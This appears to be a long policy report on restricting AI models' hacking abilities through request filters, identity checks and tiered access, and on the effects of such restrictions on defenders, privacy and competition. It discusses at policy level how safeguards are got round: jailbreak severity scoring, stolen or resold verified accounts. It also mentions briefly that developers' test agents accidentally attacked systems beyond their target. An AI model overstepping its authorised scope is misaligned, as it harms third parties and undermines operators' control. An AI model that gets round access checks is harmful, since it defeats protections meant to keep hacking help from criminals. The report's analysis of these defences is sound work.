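Even an accurate filter makes far more wrong blocks than right ones when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a product receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. The share of flags that are correct is

(0.99 × 1,000) / (0.99 × 1,000 + 0.005 × 99,999,000) ≈ 0.2%.

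The filter stops 990 malicious requests and interrupts about 500,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 500 is correct. Catching every malicious request would stop only ten more and barely change that ratio. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000, which is 1/500 of the assumed error rate of 0.5%. That assumed rate is in line with Anthropic's launch figure, since it would interrupt just under 5% of ten-request sessions.

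Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the company does after a flag. Getting an answer from a slightly weaker model is a minor inconvenience, but the company could not justify closing an account or calling the police when 499 flags in 500 are wrong. Checking the flags by hand would also be impractical, because at five minutes each the company would need about 5,200 reviewers working eight-hour days.

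Reviewing whole accounts can increase the share of reviews that find an attacker, because attackers tend to trigger the filter repeatedly and most other people don't. Suppose the malicious requests come from 50 accounts that send 20 each, and the harmless ones from about 10 million accounts that send ten each. The company reviews any account with at least three flags in a day. If false alarms fall on harmless requests at random, only about 146 innocent accounts reach three flags, so one review in four finds an attacker.

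In practice, false alarms are concentrated among certain users. If 10,000 of the innocent accounts belong to security staff and the filter flags 30% of their requests, about 6,200 of those accounts reach three flags each day, even though the overall error rate is the same.

| What the company reviews | Malicious | Harmless | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flagged request | 990 requests | About 500,000 requests | 1 in 500 |
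| Accounts with three flags, errors at random | 50 accounts | About 146 accounts | 1 in 4 |
| Accounts with three flags, errors concentrated on security staff | 50 accounts | About 6,300 accounts | 1 in 127 |

Account review is still a large improvement, since a company can check 6,300 accounts much more easily than 500,000 requests. But nearly all the people it wrongly flags are defenders, which is one reason to exempt verified professionals. It also works only after several requests have arrived, so it can't replace the filter, only supplement it.

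Anthropic already uses "account trust signals" to reduce wrong blocks, according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. It also began storing all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Business customers objected to the loss of privacy. Since September, eligible business customers have been able to use Fable without this storage while Anthropic builds a system that keeps the data on customers' own servers.

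### How a regulator could write a filter standard

A standard would first have to specify which models need a filter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member of this industry association has published a plan that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Such plans require extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. But Anthropic added Fable 5's filter even though it had placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two categories of hacking risk, which covers models that still need human help with large operations. A regulator that relied on Anthropic's levels would not have required the filter.

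The standard would need limits on both missed attacks and wrongly blocked requests. If it only required a filter to block 99% of attacks, a developer could comply by blocking everything related to security. The limit on wrongly blocked requests should apply separately to defensive work, because security staff could be blocked often even if the average rate across all users were low. The regulator would also need new attacks for each test, since developers could train their filters on a published set.

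A standard could use the proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale to determine how quickly a company must respond when a filter fails. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the scale as modelled on CVSS, the system that security staff use to rate software flaws. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Testers score a jailbreak on the four criteria that Anthropic outlined in June (gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery), and the total sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if, for example, the jailbreak reveals one devastating flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in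 widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

By this reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably have scored CJS-0, since every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit. The scale measures the added capability described in the first premise, and would give governments a reason to leave a product online after a trivial failure. It is less useful for assessing the administration's other worry, that a trivial failure may be a sign that a serious one will follow. To address that, a regulator could require a wider test of the filter after any confirmed jailbreak, whatever its score.

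Someone other than the developer should do the scoring, because the result depends heavily on which existing tools the testers choose for comparison. The comparison also has to be current. In June, a jailbreak that released all of Mythos 5's hacking ability would have been rated critical. Since November, anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs comparably on some of AISI's tests, so the same jailbreak would now score much lower. A filter designed in June may now deny defenders help that attackers can get elsewhere, so a standard should require companies to review what their filters block as well as what they miss.

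Users would also need to know when a filter has acted. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects that strict controls leave a few companies to decide how to answer people's questions. Fable 5 initially had a hidden filter against helping competitors build AI models, which Anthropic made visible after protests. Anthropic explained, in a statement reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, that a visible filter must be stronger because people can probe it for weaknesses, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Requiring notices would therefore probably lead to somewhat more wrong blocks, but users could at least recognise and report them.

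## Identity checks and tiered access

A filter cannot check whether a security tester has permission to test a system, so an AI company can instead restrict who may use a function, rather than restricting it for everyone. Security testers would have to submit documents to get access, but most users would notice no change. This method works only as well as the company can use those documents to tell testers from criminals.

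### What a check can establish

People use "identity verification" for checks on at least five different facts.

| Fact | Usual evidence | Possible use | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | An identity document, or an estimate from a face | Keeping children out | The person's name |
| Location | Internet address, payment card | Applying one country's rules | Citizenship, and the true location of anyone who uses a relay server |
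| Nationality | Passport | Applying an export rule | Where the person lives and whom they work for |
| Legal identity | Government photo ID and a live selfie | Tracing someone after a crime, enforcing a ban | What the person intends |
| Professional purpose | Employer, certificates, published work | Reserving functions for people whose job requires them | Whether the person will stay within that job |

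Proof of identity is often poor proof of other facts about a user, such as nationality. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists driving licences among the accepted documents. Most licences do not state the holder's citizenship, so this check would not have solved the nationality problem that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

Professional purpose comes closest to separating testers from thieves, but a professional can also break into a company that never hired them. A test is lawful when the owner has given permission to test that particular system, and a tester needs new permission for every job. None of the five facts proves good intent. Legal identity is useful mainly because the police can find someone who has shown a passport, and the company can recognise a banned customer who opens a new account.

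### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its scheme on 5 February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for whole teams. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April the company planned to expand the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which was giving Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

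The scheme is now called Daybreak Trusted Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the separate filters around the model GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the refusals it learned in training. Red adds access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced attacks, such as getting past a login or linking several exploits together. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of the requests, the Blue version with 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%.

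These figures measure only how often a model agrees to help, so they may understate the risk from Blue. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the Chrome browser, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard limit of 300 turns. A verified individual may therefore get substantial help with exploits when the task looks like research.

OpenAI has been more cautious with its newest models. Under the rules in force at the end of November, individuals can apply only for Blue, which does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher therefore gets the same filtered version of that model as the general public. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Approved customers must switch on reduced refusals before a request can use them, and they may not resell access or build it into a product for outsiders.

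By 3 September, thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The company also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, with priority for operators of essential services such as water and electricity, and aimed to have recipients use it within six months. The figures do not separate Blue from Red or include the number of rejected applicants, so they give little indication of how strict the vetting is.

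A stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that it went at first to a small number of approved customers because of concern about misuse. Red tier membership alone is not enough to get access. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training is meant to stop an agent from acting beyond its target, a danger that identity checks do not reduce.

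### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic started with a much smaller group but has since opened part of its scheme to individuals. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, in place since 6 October, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with a paid account | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit on users |
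| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government |

An independent researcher with a subscription and a passport can now apply to use a Mythos model, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Six months earlier, the researcher would have needed to work for one of a few dozen selected organisations. The Defense Access tier still leaves many safeguards on, and every tier prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses.

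Anthropic requires more evidence for more dangerous work. An individual who applies for Defense Access shows a photo ID, may have to take a selfie, and describes their security work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation that wants Red Team Access must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent test report, work contract or client reference. In-house testers must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Such approval is close to the most important fact to establish, but Anthropic relies largely on the applicant's word for it.

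Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that defenders cannot safely depend on a few frontier providers for access. The June suspension supports their argument, since vetted users lost Mythos 5 on the same evening that the public lost Fable 5. A hospital that builds its defences around a restricted model needs a second tool that no one else can switch off.

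### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has proposed a general version of such schemes. Under "differential access", defenders get hacking capabilities earlier or more fully than other people. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* gives developers three approaches, to be chosen according to risk:

- **Promote access:** the developer offers lower-risk capabilities openly and encourages important defenders to use them.
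- **Manage access:** the developer controls who gets medium-risk capabilities and gives priority to selected defenders.
- **Deny by default:** only a few selected defenders get capabilities comparable to those of a state.

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview in April resembled the strictest approach, and Daybreak Blue resembles the middle one. A developer would first assess what the model can do, including what others might add to it, and set a goal, such as early access for vulnerability researchers. It would then choose which defenders get access, pick one of the three approaches, and set up the technical controls.

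Choosing which defenders get access is the difficult step. IAPS recommends judging them by how securely they can use the model and by how much society depends on them. A large bank does well on both criteria. A rural hospital may be essential to its region but have only one overworked technician and a poorly protected network, from which an attacker could steal its access. If developers select mainly for secure use, the organisations that most need help will get access last.

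That problem explains much of what IAPS asks of governments. It wants them to help evaluate models, fund research on defensive tools, and write technical guidance on access controls. It also recommends incentives for developers to serve critical defenders, as well as grants and training for local governments and infrastructure operators. Governments could provide security services directly to organisations without the staff to run a model. None of these measures would ban public use of any model, and a government could adopt them all without settling whether public access is dangerous, because they also help if attackers already have an open-weight model.

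### What providers can already enforce

Much of the technology needed for identity checks and tiered access already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon for twenty ways of governing a model while people use it. It found that all four companies authenticate accounts, keep logs that link requests to customers, limit access by customer, and can restrict the regions in which a model runs. If a government required these functions, the companies could probably comply fairly quickly.

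But an authenticated account shows only that the same customer has logged in again. Ansari distinguishes this from the full "know your customer" check that banks perform. He also rated each method against opponents with different resources and roles. Account identity was relevant in six of the twelve combinations of resources and role, and he judged it adequate in two, partly effective in two and inadequate in two. Of all twenty methods, thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user backed by a state. These ratings are mainly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five.

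Checking identity is cheap. Stripe, a payments company, has advertised a document and selfie check for $1.50. At that price, verifying 100 million users would cost $150 million, and verifying only the 1% who want security functions would cost $1.5 million. Assessing professional purpose costs more because someone has to read the evidence. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but says reviews are taking longer because of high demand.

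A verified account can still end up with the wrong person if a thief steals the login or the customer lends or sells it. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys since 1 September, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Anthropic requires members to replace the access keys for its developer interface at least every seven days, and from 15 December Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. The French-speaking activist relied on stolen keys for a month, and weekly expiry would have forced the activist to keep stealing new ones.

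Neither identity checks nor tiered access stops a customer who knowingly passes access to someone else. Resellers already operate at scale with ordinary accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that one network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Requiring a photo ID and a selfie makes reselling harder, because the reseller then needs a willing or deceived person, or a convincing forgery, for each account.

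The longer a verified account lasts, the less an identity check hinders an attacker, who can spread the account's price over more targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that an account costs $200 and a frontier model's work costs $40 per target. If the account lasts for 1,000 targets, the check adds 20 cents per target. If the company detects the misuse and closes the account after five, the check adds $40 per target, which doubles the cost. An attacker who can do the same work with an open-weight model for $60 per target would then switch. Identity checks therefore need quick monitoring to have much effect, and even then they may only move the attack to another model.

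Legitimate resellers create a different difficulty, because the developer may not directly know the many businesses that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic makes these customers link their cloud accounts to a verified Anthropic account. It still restricts its programme on Amazon's service, Bedrock, which does not yet support human review of automated safety warnings. Security firms need separate approval to use the programme for clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients write their own requests to the model. OpenAI is putting its restricted models into outside security companies' products, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). This reaches more defenders, but protection depends partly on how well each security company knows its customers.

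Some honest people will fail the check. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Most of them are unlikely to apply for a hacking model, but a check on all AI use would exclude them. A check on security functions alone would exclude different people, including researchers who work under pseudonyms. OpenAI also excludes anyone under 18, although some teenagers are good at finding software flaws. Anthropic rejects photocopies, temporary paper documents and digital driving licences, but it lets people try again with another document and ask for help if they still fail.

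### China's real-name rules

China has required identity checks for online services on a scale that no AI company has attempted. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires companies that provide internet access, phone lines, messaging or online publishing to verify their customers' real identities. Most websites do this through the customer's phone number, which the phone company has already matched to an identity card. Since December 2019, buying a new number has also required a face scan. Rules that took effect in January 2023 extended real-name checks to services that generate text, images and voices with AI. Users can still use a pseudonym, but the authorities can find out who they are.

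People have continued to evade identity checks despite these powers. In August 2021 China limited children to about three hours of online games a week and required game companies to enforce the limit through real-name accounts. Chinese media soon found traders renting out adults' accounts for a popular game at 33 yuan, about $5, for two hours. Tencent, the game's owner, said it had sued or warned more than 20 such businesses. Criminals also buy phone numbers registered to other people, and the police have run a national campaign against that trade since 2020.

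David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from before and after China introduced an earlier limit on children's gaming in November 2019, and found no fall in heavy play. This is limited evidence about identity checks, because the data did not identify which players were children and enforcement was weaker than it was after 2021. The rental market is more useful evidence, because if people will pay to borrow an adult's identity for two hours of a game, criminals will pay for a verified account that helps them steal.

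China also has a national identity database and can impose the same rule on every domestic company. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have to judge documents from most of the world's countries, and a customer who fails one company's check can try a competitor. But a company that checks a few thousand security professionals can examine each one far more closely than a Chinese game company examines millions of players.

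### The privacy objection

People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and politics, often because they would rather not ask someone who knows them. If every account were tied to a passport, some would stop asking. Paying customers can already be traced through their banks, so people who use free accounts under a nickname would lose the most privacy.

Stored ID documents are a further risk. The company Persona collects and holds the ID images and selfies for Claude, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on them or share them for marketing, and that it discloses them when the law requires it. Images held by a contractor can still leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users.

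A user's stored conversations may be more sensitive than the passport used to check their identity. Anthropic generally requires members of its programme to let it store their data so that it can detect misuse, with exemptions for some organisations. A security tester's conversations may describe flaws that a client has not yet fixed, alongside the tester's real name. Anyone who stole those records would have a list of ways into the clients' networks. Ansari considers monitoring individual requests legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and finds that its legal basis is unsettled and varies by country.

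Developers could also share lists of banned users, so that someone banned from Claude couldn't open a ChatGPT account the same day. But a wrongly banned researcher could then lose access to every leading model at once, and only the company that issued the ban could correct it. A common identity-check supplier would make a shared list easier to build. Persona, which verifies some Claude users, also checks ages for ChatGPT and Roblox, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. That does not mean these companies share bans, and Anthropic says identity data stays with the company and its fraud-prevention partners unless the law requires disclosure.

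The bills before Congress regulate AI developers, and the companies' rules let most people use the ordinary products without showing a passport. Fears on social media that everyone will need a licence to use AI go well beyond these plans. News coverage can make ID checks sound broader than they are. In April, a TechRadar article began by saying that Claude users would soon need government ID "in order to use the service", then explained that the requirement concerned "certain capabilities". Biometric Update quoted Anthropic as limiting it to a "small number of cases".

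The best reply to the privacy objection is to check only people who want high-risk functions. Most users then keep their anonymity, and a leak exposes far fewer identity documents. This depends on a filter that can accurately detect high-risk requests. If it often mistakes ordinary programming for hacking, a check meant for a few specialists will gradually spread to much of the programming profession.

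An identity check can also confirm a single fact about a person without revealing the rest. A government can digitally sign a record of someone's name, birth date and nationality. The person's phone can then use the signed record to prove mathematically that they are over 18, without disclosing their name or birth date. The European Union has told its member states to offer, by the end of 2026, digital identity wallets that can share selected facts. A professional body could sign a record of a security tester's qualifications in the same way.

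Such a proof can also include a code that stays the same each time a person uses one company but differs between companies. Anthropic could then keep a banned user out without knowing their name, and could not match them to an OpenAI account. The police could no longer trace an attacker through the developer, unless the body that signed the record could reveal the name under a court order. Only a network's owner can confirm that a tester currently has permission to attack it, so no such record can prove this. Anthropic does not yet accept digital identity documents, so a customer who wants to prove one fact has to show the whole identity card.

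## Effects on defenders, users, competition and other countries

The fifth premise is that a restriction prevents more harm than it causes. An identity check that only security specialists have to pass has little effect on the public, whereas a ban on a leading model affects volunteer programmers, ordinary customers, rival companies and allied governments. Most claims about these harms are predictions. The best data track how quickly programmers patch the flaws that AI finds, but don't measure attacks prevented or money saved.

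### Defenders who rely on public products

A large bank can apply for vetted access to a model and pay staff to act on what it finds. A rural water company's only technician, or a volunteer who maintains a free program, usually works with products that anyone can sign up for. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes small businesses, open-source projects and local utilities as particularly vulnerable and urges Congress to fund their defences. Woodward and Rogoyski expect AI to widen the gap between strong and weak defenders because its benefits go to those who can get, afford and operate the best systems.

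Students and independent researchers are often skilled but have nobody to vouch for them. Anthropic's lowest vetted tier now accepts individuals, but only organisations can apply for the tier that allows authorised break-in tests. A student who wants to practise writing exploits has no client whose permission they can show. If public products also block this, the student will probably use an open-weight model instead.

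It is hard to say how much protection these people would lose. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 IBM study in which breaches cost over $2 million less on average at organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security. Those organisations may also have had bigger budgets and better general security, and the study predates every model that governments now want to restrict. Mosk's study of Claude Mythos Preview has a proper comparison group but concerns software companies with privileged access. Neither study measures what a small firm gains from a chat app.

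Some defenders can benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Security, a product for Anthropic's business customers, uses Mythos 5 to scan code that the customer owns and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free periodic scans for open-source projects. These services reduce the harm that restricting the model does to people who write software. They do little for the water company, which runs programs it bought and has no source code to submit. Its technician mainly needs help with reading logs, choosing which patches to install first and repairing settings. A ban would take away this help, which a public model with a good filter can provide.

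### The open letter and the case for wide access

On 14 June, two days after the order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. They came from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, according to Bloomberg Government. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it, and that programmers and security teams needed AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

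Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter. By 16 June it had nearly 150 signatures, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". Other experts feared that AI companies would stop building tools for defenders, but that has not happened so far. By November both Anthropic and OpenAI had expanded their security programmes, and OpenAI had released a new model for vetted defenders. However, the government lifted the order after 18 days, so this is only weak evidence of what a lasting ban would do.

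The letter is good evidence of what security professionals thought, though many of the signers worked for companies that use or sell such tools. It was about an order that cut off both the vetted model and the public one. If a rule restricted only consumer products, most of the signers' companies could still apply for the stronger, vetted model, so their main complaint would apply mostly to defenders who cannot pass the vetting.

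In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Ferren, a former Defense Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a broader case for access. He argues that China will eventually have models as good at hacking as Mythos whatever the United States does, so the United States should use its lead to fix as much software as possible. He wants as many defenders as possible to have the tools, even if some criminals get them too. He compares this to open-source software and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), which expose weaknesses but make software safer over time.

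The comparison holds only if somebody fixes the flaws that everyone can now find. Ferren recognises this and asks the government to fund faster patching and the testing of neglected open-source and industrial software. He also doubts that AI companies will keep subsidising defenders once they have shareholders to satisfy.

### The backlog of fixes

Anthropic publishes figures on the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which readers can use to check whether flaws are being fixed as fast as they are found. A message on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026) quoted the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them to 2 November.

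| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic's total grew by about 21 reports a day, while maintainers released about three patches a day, which protect only the users who install them. The number of flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Some of that increase in unpatched flaws was unavoidable, since maintainers had little time to deal with the latest reports. The May and November totals are not quite comparable, because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicates in November.

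Critics have understated how many of the flaws found by Glasswing have been repaired. Maintainers have released patches for 629 of them, according to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them after early September, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports the same total. Cornelißen explains that the lower figure includes only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, so the higher one is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its article by advertising its own products.

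VulnCheck also misread the more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second record of a flaw that Anthropic had already logged itself. VulnCheck took the duplicates as a sign that other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending.

Even so, there is a shortage of people. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report the others faster. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

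Unreviewed reports leave the checking to maintainers, who are often volunteers. According to the Atlantic Council, the lead developer of curl, a widely used data transfer program, said that security reports had doubled in a year. VulnCheck reports that curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, rated six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen notes that since 26 October curl's developers have accepted reports of low or medium severity only in public. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

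Pesoli and colleagues explain with a simple cost model why cheaper discovery does not lead to equally cheap repairs. Suppose a model produces *N* reports, of which a share *p* describe real flaws. The cost per accepted fix is

(*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *p*),

where *G* is the cost of generating the reports, *V* of checking them, *R* of preparing tests and patches, and *T* of the maintainers' review and release work. To take invented figures, let half of 1,000 reports be correct, and let the four costs be $10,000, $200,000, $150,000 and $100,000. Each fix then costs $920. If finding flaws became free, a fix would still cost $900. If AI instead halved the cost of checking reports and preparing patches, a fix would cost $570.

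The backlog therefore weakens the claim that defenders mainly need more power to find flaws. It does not support banning the whole product, because coding agents can also reproduce crashes and draft patches, which is the work in short supply. The backlog also came from a vetted programme, so restricting public access would not have prevented it. But wide access could make it worse. In March, before the strongest models existed, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described automated, low-quality reports flooding popular projects, and maintainers of smaller projects who feared theirs would be next.

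Finding flaws faster than people can fix them can still help some defenders. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla, which pays staff to maintain Firefox, fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos in a single version of the browser, 180 of them rated high severity. Flaws become more dangerous if they are still unpatched when attackers get an equally good model. Now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, attackers can probably find some of the 4,458 unpatched flaws.

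### Ordinary users and software work

Most of the public probably lost little in June, because they could use Opus 4.8 instead. Woodward and Rogoyski mention a more serious loss among businesses that had built the withdrawn models into their daily operations and had to stop mid-task.

People interviewed by Bloomberg Government made several predictions about software work but gave no measurements. Camille Stewart Gloster, the former deputy national cyber director, said that a blunt restriction could slow patching and push staff towards less transparent workarounds. Neither she nor the open letter's signers estimated how many hours or releases companies had lost.

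Data from June are of little use for such an estimate, because programmers had hardly had time to change how they worked before they all lost Fable 5 at once. The filter on the current model would allow a better study of how much a wrong block harms a programmer's work. An AI developer could pick harmless coding requests that the filter had flagged, let the stronger model complete a random half of them, and compare how many finished programs pass their tests in each half.

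### Concentration of power

The Stimson Center, a think tank, argues that access restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. Once the public accepts that only vetted people should use the best models, a company or agency has to decide who qualifies. A company that controls access also decides which questions its model will answer, and a government that can withdraw a product can use the threat of withdrawal against a company it dislikes. The center accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right, but warns that companies with worse motives could use the same methods later.

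Its other objection is that restrictions divert money and attention from repairing weak systems. As evidence of neglect, it cites the administration's proposal to cut the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's budget by $700 million for 2027. The cut may well harm security, but there is no obvious reason to blame it on the restrictions, since sending one company a letter costs the government very little.

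Regulation can favour large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. Many of the proposed laws avoid this by exempting smaller developers. Anthropic's proposal, for example, sets a revenue threshold of $500 million, at which the same cost would be 4% of revenue.

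Compliance is also cheap compared with developing a leading model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 processors, the usual size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Another $20 million for compliance would not deter anyone who can raise that much. Fixed costs matter more for the small companies that build products on top of these models. If a rule made each of them verify its own customers, a two-person security start-up would need much the same verification system as a large competitor.

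A list of privileged partners is a more serious threat to competition. If two firms sell security tests and only one has Mythos, that firm can find flaws its rival cannot, until the rival gets access or an open-weight model catches up. Project Glasswing may have given its partners such a lead. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged the project into the present three-tier scheme in October. Open applications with published criteria reduce the first partners' advantage, although small firms may still struggle to meet the criteria.

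When officials choose the partners, companies also have a reason to please those officials. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Government that companies would end up "competing for political favors". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, expects the same pressure on AI developers. Each developer negotiates alone with the government, and one that has already quarrelled with it, as Anthropic had, can hardly refuse its demands. The commentary proposes a common standard for access, which would give developers firmer grounds to resist improper demands.

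These arguments about partner lists and political favours are plausible, but they are based on incentives rather than measured effects. A researcher could measure the effect by comparing the sales of security firms that were on the Glasswing list with those of similar firms that were not.

Competition would suffer most if a government restricted open-weight models as well. In July, amid reports that the US government was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mozilla published a joint statement defending open models. Its members argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the leading closed-model developers did not sign the original statement and that two of them were arguing the opposite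 in Washington that week. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells processors to people who run open models, and limits on Chinese models would protect American developers from cheap competition.

### The gap between internal and public models

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has pointed out that delaying a model's public release while its developer keeps using it widens the gap between what the company has and what the public sees. If the company uses the withheld model to develop the next one, it may already have much more capable AI by the time the public learns what the withheld model can do. Outsiders then have less warning and time to examine the technology or adapt to it.

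The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate holds, a delay of *d* months means that the company's models can handle tasks 2^(*d*/4.7) times as long as the models the public has seen can. The factor is about 1.6 for a three-month delay and 2.4 for six months. GPT-5.6's twelve-day delay in the summer hardly matters by this measure, but a partner stage with no time limit could.

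Companies can inform the public by publishing test results, as Anthropic did in the long model card for Mythos Preview, but readers who cannot try a model have reason to doubt its developer's account. Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that the company was asking people to trust it. VulnCheck's analyst wondered whether Glasswing was a marketing campaign. Tests by a government institute answer some of these doubts, but people may still be slower to believe a report about a capable agent than their own experience of using one.

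A filter harms public knowledge much less than a delay does. It hides the model's hacking ability, but anyone can still see how well the model programs, reasons or works alone for hours. A model that is too dangerous to release even with a filter may also be too dangerous for the company's own staff to use freely. The accidental attacks from developers' test systems in the summer add to this concern. Of the bills before Congress, the SAFE AI Act deals with this risk most directly, because it would require tests before internal use.

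### Allied countries

Allied governments learned in June that the United States could cut off their access to a leading model overnight. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Ferren notes that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly gave the other G7 leaders a similar warning. Ferren thinks restricting allies' access also harms American security, since US bases in countries such as Japan depend on local power, water and communications.

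Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a ban on foreigners can take the best model from an ally's defenders while attackers continue with open-weight models, stolen accounts or jailbreaks. How much an ally loses depends largely on the form of the restriction. A nationality rule shuts out a British hospital that a filter applied equally everywhere would treat like an American one. Lutnick's first exemption, on 26 June, also left out allies, because it restored Mythos 5 only to selected American institutions.

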